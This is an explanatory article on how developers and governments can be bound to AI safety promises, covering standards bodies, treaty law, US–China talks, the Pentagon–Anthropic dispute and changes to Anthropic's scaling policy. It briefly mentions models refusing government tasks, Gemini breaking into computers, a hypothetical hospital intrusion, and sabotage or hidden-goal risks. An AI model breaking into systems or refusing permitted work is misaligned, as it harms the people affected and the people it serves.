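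Suppose an engineer at a developer drafts a clause requiring outside tests before every release, and the engineer's country votes for it. This doesn't commit the developer, which gave the engineer permission to attend meetings but not authority to bind the company to a testing regime. In some national committees, including American ones, companies are members and vote in their own names, but they vote only on whether to publish the text. Each company decides separately whether to adopt it.

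The drafters can commit the standards body, though. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at one of Hydrolevel's competitors served on one of the society's committees. He helped produce a letter on the society's behalf suggesting that Hydrolevel's boiler device broke the safety code. The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law because its volunteers had acted with apparent authority.

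Outsiders often cannot tell whose interests an expert represents. The European Commission said that JTC 21's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, one member voluntarily disclosed being a consultant who leads Norwegian work on several of the standards and also advises clients on the AI Act.

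Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission answered with a survey by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. A headcount doesn't settle whether companies dominate, because a company that pays someone to draft full time may have more influence than several volunteers, and an "independent" may have corporate clients. The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she still asked it in November to get more openness from the standards bodies.

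### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Optional standards can still have legal force. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and judges often look to industry standards to decide what that means. If a developer ignores a well-known standard for isolating its tests and a model then breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital could cite the standard in court, along with any part the developer's own engineers played in writing it. Some laws also let companies use standards in their defense. In Texas, a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially followed NIST's framework or a comparable one.

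A standard can change how a company behaves, because its lawyers will urge it to follow a standard that a court might use against it. But a court can require more than the standard does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. AI developers who write themselves an easy standard could likewise be held liable even if they follow it.

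This pressure depends on someone suffering harm, suing and proving what caused it, and on a standard existing. For tests of the most dangerous capabilities, a court in 2026 would find company policies, the EU code and reports like the Forum's, but little resembling an agreed method.

### The Signatory Taskforce and the Accord's missing standards

Two groups of developers could help to fill that gap. One is the Signatory Taskforce of the EU code, which the AI Office announced in February 2026 and chairs. Companies that have signed the code may join, and most have (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). The taskforce is meant to help signatories apply the code coherently (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). At its fourth meeting, in July, members discussed safety, systemic risk and copyright with the AI Office (CADE, *Fourth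 GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*).

That role lets the Taskforce work out a common reading of a vague measure. The Taskforce cannot rewrite the code, which the AI Office reviews at least every two years, or accept a new text on a company's behalf. A common reading could still matter a great deal, because the AI Office has had power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August, and the European Commission says that for signatories it will focus on whether they follow the code. The Commission would find it awkward to reject an interpretation that its own officials helped to shape. Two of the Accord's six companies, Meta and Nvidia, have no place in these discussions because they are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

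The other group is the Accord's signatories. Zuckerberg called the document a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times. In early December it was not publicly clear whether the six had begun to write the shared standards they promised. The January deadline covers only each company's internal standards, so the companies could meet it with six different documents.

A shared standard would have to settle what the external auditor does. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's own tests, by repeating them or reviewing the method, and testing the model with methods the auditor chooses. An auditor who only confirms the developer's tests may miss dangers those tests were not designed to find. The Accord's wording allows either approach, so for now each company can choose.

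## What government delegates can promise on behalf of developers

A government can require developers on its territory to meet a safety standard, and it can promise another government that it will do so. That promise works only if the delegate commits the state and the state then makes private companies comply.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Under article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, text on Wikisource), a delegate normally produces *full powers*, a document in which the state names the person who may negotiate or sign for it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one. Donald Trump could therefore sign an AI treaty without full powers. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would need them unless the circumstances made clear that both states meant to treat him as a representative. If someone without authority signs anyway,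 the signature has no legal effect until the state confirms it.

A major treaty usually takes five steps:

1. Delegates agree on a text.
2. An authorised person signs it. From then on the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the terms.
3. The state obtains the approval that its own law requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides.
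4. The state ratifies the treaty by handing over a formal document.
5. The treaty enters into force, often after a set number of states have ratified it.

American presidents also conclude many international agreements without the Senate, relying on a statute or on their own constitutional powers. Other governments can hold the United States to these agreements as firmly as to a treaty.

A state that regrets a treaty may argue that its delegate broke the state's own law on who can conclude treaties. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this argument only if the breach concerned a rule of fundamental importance and was "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002), Nigeria argued that a border declaration its head of state had signed in 1975 was invalid because the country's Supreme Military Council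 had never approved it. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument because Cameroon had no duty to keep up with Nigeria's constitutional rules and heads of state can ordinarily sign for their countries. The result resembles apparent authority in company law.

Any official can issue a political declaration without parliamentary approval, and a later government can drop it without breaking international law. Governments can therefore issue declarations quickly. They published the Bletchley Declaration, for example, on the first day of a two-day summit.

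An agreement between states is legally binding if they meant it to be, and its label or format is only evidence of that intention. Even a spoken statement can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court ruled that his statement bound Norway. But he was answering a formal request from the Danish government, and a remark to reporters would rarely show the same intention.

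### From the state to the company

If the United States agreed by treaty to cap the computing power used in training, the treaty would bind the federal government. OpenAI could normally ignore the cap until American law applied it to companies.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is an example of that gap. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international obligation, but held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction could compel Texas, because Congress had not passed a law requiring compliance. Texas executed José Medellín that August. A developer that received a presidential order to stop a training run could similarly argue that the order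 was not binding without a law from Congress. Other countries could still hold the United States responsible, since article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not let a state use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

A company's conduct does not automatically count as the state's, either. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed this in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Article 5 covers private bodies that a law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company running a prison. A developer that exceeds a training cap to beat a competitor fits neither article. Article 8 would apply if a defence ministry had secretly ordered the run, and article 5 might make private auditors' decisions the state's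 if a law let them license training runs.

Courts require strong proof of control before they attribute a private group's conduct to a state. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, armed and trained a rebel force, but did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States without proof that it controlled the operations in which they took place. A subsidy or a state shareholding would therefore not be enough to attribute a developer's conduct to a state, including in the case of Chinese companies with state investors.

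A state can still be at fault under a duty of *due diligence* if it fails to make a serious effort to prevent harm by people it can regulate, though it does not have to guarantee success. The most useful precedent comes from seabed mining, where private companies explore the international seabed under a state's sponsorship. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsoring state must pass laws and supervise its companies, not just sign contracts with them. A state that meets these requirements is not liable for a company's breach.

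Under an AI treaty of the same kind, a government's compliance would depend on its laws and inspections. The United States would violate the treaty if it had no law on training limits, even if every developer stayed within them. It would still comply if it enforced a good law and one developer secretly evaded it. Negotiators who want a stronger commitment would have to make the state responsible for whether developers stay within the limits.

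### Promises that fail at home

A delegate's promise can fail even if the delegate holds full powers and sincerely intends to keep it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game in which negotiators bargain with foreign governments and also have to win over legislators, ministries, companies and voters at home. Putnam called this domestic process ratification, a term he used broadly to include informal approval by anyone whose cooperation the deal requires.

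He calls the range of deals that would pass at home the *win-set*, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. For example, the United States and China might negotiate how long a developer must wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. If Congress would accept at most 60 days and China insists on at least 30, any figure from 30 to 60 would be acceptable to both. If an election then lowered the American maximum to 20 days, the overlap would disappear, and a president who had already agreed to 45 could not get Congress to approve it.

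Putnam used the term *involuntary defection* for cases where a state breaks its promise because its leaders failed to get it ratified at home. For example, Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in person in 1919, and the Senate then refused to approve it. In voluntary defection, the leaders could keep the promise but choose not to.

An American delegation that promised limits on training might be unable to deliver them, because Congress might not pass the law, a court might strike it down, or the next president might stop enforcing it. Two Chinese analysts disagreed about how far the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, had changed Trump's position. Guo Shan of Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told a state-run newspaper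 that Trump's basic approach to China had not changed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Wu was describing what Trump wants rather than what he can deliver, so both analysts can be right.

A formal vote poses little risk to a Chinese delegation, because the Standing Committee does not defy the Communist Party's leadership. Informal ratification is harder. Provinces compete to attract AI companies and may not look hard for violations, ministries that want China to catch up may interpret a limit narrowly, and developers may move the work elsewhere. Some developers already rent computing power abroad. CNA reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. A Chinese limit that covered only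 machines inside China would not apply to training done on rented machines abroad.

When a government breaks a promise, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was unable to keep it or changed its mind. A small win-set, meaning that few deals would win approval at home, also helps in bargaining, because a negotiator can refuse a concession by saying that Congress would never accept it. The other side therefore has good reason to doubt the same excuse when a promise is broken. One remedy is for the limits to begin only when both countries have passed the laws needed to enforce them.

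Domestic politics can also help governments reach agreements. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam argued that each government included people who already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, and that the summit gave them more influence. The developers' employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could have a similar role in a negotiation on AI.

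### What Trump and Xi said they had agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced in a fact sheet a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in its own summary. The same day, Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI development, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

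In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the next US-China meeting by saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account attributes this statement to Xi alone, but records that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

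Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On television the same day, Bessent said that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Later in the interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

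No written statement released after the talks included the US and Chinese leaders' agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
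|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry summary |
| Keeping AI under human control (November) | Bessent, in his speech before the meeting | Xi's remarks, in the official account |
| Joint guardrails (November) | Trump, speaking to reporters | Not in the official account |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent, on television | Not in the official account |

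The presidents may well have discussed military AI and agreed about it in general terms. Joe Biden and Xi left better evidence of their November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that the White House included the agreement in a statement and the official Chinese summary echoed it. This was still only a political declaration, but each side could quote the other's text.

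Nothing the two governments announced in 2026 would require a developer to do anything. The incident channel comes closest, because a government can report only the incidents it hears about. Google waited until newspapers had the story before publicly acknowledging Gemini's break-ins, so the channel would work better if developers had a legal duty to tell their own government promptly.

### How much control each government has

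The US government has more control over hardware and its own purchases than over training. It uses export rules to restrict which chips may leave the country, and Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, though he did not say under what law. No federal statute lets an official stop a company from training a model inside the country. State laws mostly require disclosure, and the federal vetting that Trump ordered in June is optional.

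Presidents have tried to fill such gaps with older laws. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry in the national interest, to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A ban would go much further than a reporting duty, and a president might need Congress to authorize it. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not given him that power.

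The administration is also divided over the technology it would be negotiating about. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, as did Jensen Huang, who signed the Accord for Nvidia and has since resigned as its chief executive. Bessent was more hawkish, according to KJZZ. A Chinese negotiator cannot know which official will be writing the rules in a year.

China has more formal control over what companies offer the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Under article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The authorities can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. But article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to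 the public in mainland China, so regulators cannot use these measures to control a training run inside a laboratory. A Chinese delegation that promised training limits would need a new rule, as an American one would.

Chinese officials can intervene quickly in technology companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 they had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from app stores within days of its listing in New York. State investors also hold small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, in subsidiaries of some large technology companies. If officials told a Chinese developer to stop training, it would be unlikely to sue and even less likely to win.

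A government that can stop one company within a week may not supervise dozens of them steadily. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes Chinese technology regulation as swinging between long periods of leniency and sudden crackdowns. If she is right, Beijing could halt a particular training run more easily than Washington could, but might tolerate many small violations before acting. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which no government can recall. Foreign negotiators would want to know how often China inspects its developers, as well as how severely it can punish them.

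### The Pentagon against Anthropic's limits

Governments do not always want more limits than companies do. In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on two of its own.

The facts come mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models or enforce the limits by technical means.

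In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

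The Pentagon made the designation under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, by two votes to one |
| Basis for calling Anthropic a risk | None that suggested it would sabotage its models | Its ability to influence its models |
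| Illegal retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked, but not that it could punish the company across the whole defence industry for its views.

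The appeals court's majority thought that the law did not require malice. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority still found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for the government. Lin had examined one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had fixed the problem.

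Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (MLex, 2026) reports that the government had argued this in advance. The rulings' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Every developer trains its own models and can update them, and according to Lin, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. If the ability to influence a model is enough to justify a designation, a defence secretary could designate almost any developer that refused a contract term.

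Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Elected governments are supposed to decide how wars are fought, and a commander should not discover mid-operation that a vendor objects. That argument justifies choosing another supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for barring other contractors from using Claude.

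Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover any contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still undecided, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

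Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, may have helped Anthropic's argument on 20 November when he said on television that the company was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Bessent gave his interview about keeping humans in military decisions on the same channel that day. One part of the government was announcing an unwritten limit on autonomous warfare while another was defending its punishment of a company that had put a similar limit in a contract.

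The dispute weakens any promise an American delegate can make about developers' own safeguards. A developer with large government contracts now has to consider that keeping those safeguards could cost it the contracts and its business with other defence suppliers.

### A federal power to stop training

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law that would let the government block risky training by the leading developers, a power it currently lacks. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei does not support a general pause.

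With a law like this, a president could promise China a waiting period that a federal agency already had the power to enforce, which would remove one of the main causes of involuntary defection. Such a law would be hard to pass. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. VOA reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

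David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. The objection is strongest against the assessments and tests, because a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford them more easily than a new competitor can, and its experts would probably help design them. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Anthropic would still benefit from knowing that OpenAI and Google had to wait too.

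The government's actions against Anthropic, Amodei's company, are also a reason to draft the blocking power narrowly. According to Lin, the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify. A law could require the agency to publish its criteria and record its findings before it stops a training run, and could give the developer a quick hearing in court.

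## Ability to carry out a promise

If a law let officials stop a training run, any developer would be technically able to comply, since it would only have to switch off its machines. Most safety promises are technically harder to keep. For example, protecting a model from foreign spies takes staff, equipment and techniques that a company may not have, and it may learn how much it lacks only after it has signed the agreement.

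### Four reasons for failure

Suppose the signer had authority, nobody overruled the promise and the staff followed orders. The promise can still fail for any of four reasons:

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | A developer has a working test programme but skips it to launch before a rival | A penalty |
| Lack of means | A developer promises to guard its models around the clock but has too few security staff | Money and time |
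| Nobody knows how | A developer promises to prove that a model has no hidden goals | Research |
| Bearable only if rivals do the same | A developer promises to wait six months while its competitors carry on | A joint agreement or a law |

A company that blames its rivals for its decision to race may be giving the real reason or an excuse. For example, a developer might gain 10 if every company waits, 5 if every company races, and nothing if it waits alone. If it would gain 8 by racing while the others wait, it would keep a joint promise to wait, because 10 is better. If it would gain 12 that way, it would break the promise as soon as the others kept theirs. While everyone is racing, an outsider cannot tell which kind of developer this is, because either kind would race and claim to want a joint pause.

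Whether a developer can keep a promise also depends on the form of the promise. A developer that promises to have a certain defence by January may fail because it lacks the means. If it instead promises not to train a stronger model until it has the defence, lack of means is no excuse for breaking the promise, because it can always wait.

### Why states break agreements

International relations scholars debated a similar problem in the 1990s. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties and that few breaches are deliberate. They attributed the others to ambiguous treaty language, governments' lack of money or expertise, and the years that large changes take, which make many states look non-compliant early on. They therefore preferred clarification, reporting and practical help to punishment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987,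 which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and a fund created in 1990 helped them pay for the change.

In their reply, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but asked what states would have done without the treaties. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done otherwise. A treaty that requires only what states already planned to do will have near-perfect compliance and almost no effect. A deeper treaty makes cheating more profitable, so it needs stronger enforcement.

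Their reasoning can take the form of a simple inequality. A party that cares only about its own gains keeps a promise if

G < p × L

where G is what it would gain by breaking the promise, p is the chance that others find out, and L is what it would then lose. If launching six weeks early is worth $2 billion to a developer, and outsiders would notice the breach half the time, the loss has to exceed $4 billion. For a promised delay worth $4 billion to break, it has to exceed $8 billion.

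If Chayes and Chayes are right about AI companies too, pledges will probably fail mostly where the wording is vague or the science is immature, and clearer definitions and more time should help. If Downs and colleagues are right, companies will probably keep cheap pledges, such as publishing a safety framework, and weaken expensive ones shortly before the costs come due. The two predictions are hard to tell apart because the most difficult promises are often the most expensive. They differ most clearly over a promise that is expensive but technically easy, such as a promise to pause.

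### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could make them safe. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required them according to what a model could do. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have the next level of safeguards in place.

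A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the clause to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic loosened its restrictions on those grounds, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

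Nine versions had appeared by July 2026:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commits to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause; moves stronger safeguards into recommendations for the industry |
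| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives its Trust a say in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research |

The change in version 2.1 is an early example of a promise that nobody knew how to keep. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level safeguards but no full definition of the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's changelog two months before the release, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. That explanation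 is plausible, but anyone who checked only the main version history would have missed the change.

### What version 3.0 gave up

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept the third-level safeguards among Anthropic's own commitments. It also introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company says are not "hard commitments".

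The most expensive safeguards became industry-wide recommendations. RAND, an American research organisation, grades model-weight security from one to five. Security Level 4 would protect weights against theft by state-level attackers, and Anthropic's old policy had called for roughly that standard at its higher thresholds. Security Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, and RAND has described it as "currently not possible".

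Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the change, gives three main reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.
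- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help from governments and rivals.

The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very burdensome duty or a pause.

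Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, and the limits of current security are a good reason not to promise Level 5 by a certain date. But neither prevented Anthropic from pausing. The promise to pause was meant for when safeguards were not ready, so of these reasons, only the argument about rivals justifies dropping it. On this point, Downs and colleagues predict the outcome better than Chayes and Chayes.

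The timing also fits their prediction. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold but that ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. However, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the model had not reached the threshold, and this covered part of what the detailed case would have covered.

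### Broken promise or honest correction?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He thought the company was right to admit the change openly but should still face consequences for it. He based his case partly on what employees had told outsiders. When a critic complained in an online discussion that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees told him that the policy bound the company.

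Hubinger later said that he had been describing where the lines were, not predicting that they would never move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that many staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Anthropic's best defence in the policy's text is that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The escape clause is a weaker defence, because even the widened clause applied only if another developer reached a threshold first, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 lets Anthropic reach a threshold first.

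Williams and Freund at first took a negative view of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its own view would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

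This comparison leaves out a fourth option, which the article suggests elsewhere. Competition may make an open-ended pause unbearable, so Anthropic could have replaced it with smaller promises that it could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or a board vote to approve deploying any model above a certain capability.

### Threshold reached, training delayed

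Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, again delaying if necessary. The policy requires no delay when several developers are close together and at least one may be careless. Dario Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this is probably the usual situation.

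A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In version 3.4, Anthropic added that AI tools do not meet the threshold if they merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

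Outside experts also had trouble judging whether models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR had access to extensive private data and agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

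On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the first statement is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

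The February rewrite therefore began to matter within nine months. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to protect any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress from state-level theft, or to pause. That requirement might not yet have applied in November, because it depended on such a model actually existing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all its critical development work, and outside review of its reports, but Level 4 security remains a recommendation.

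Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that it wanted better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

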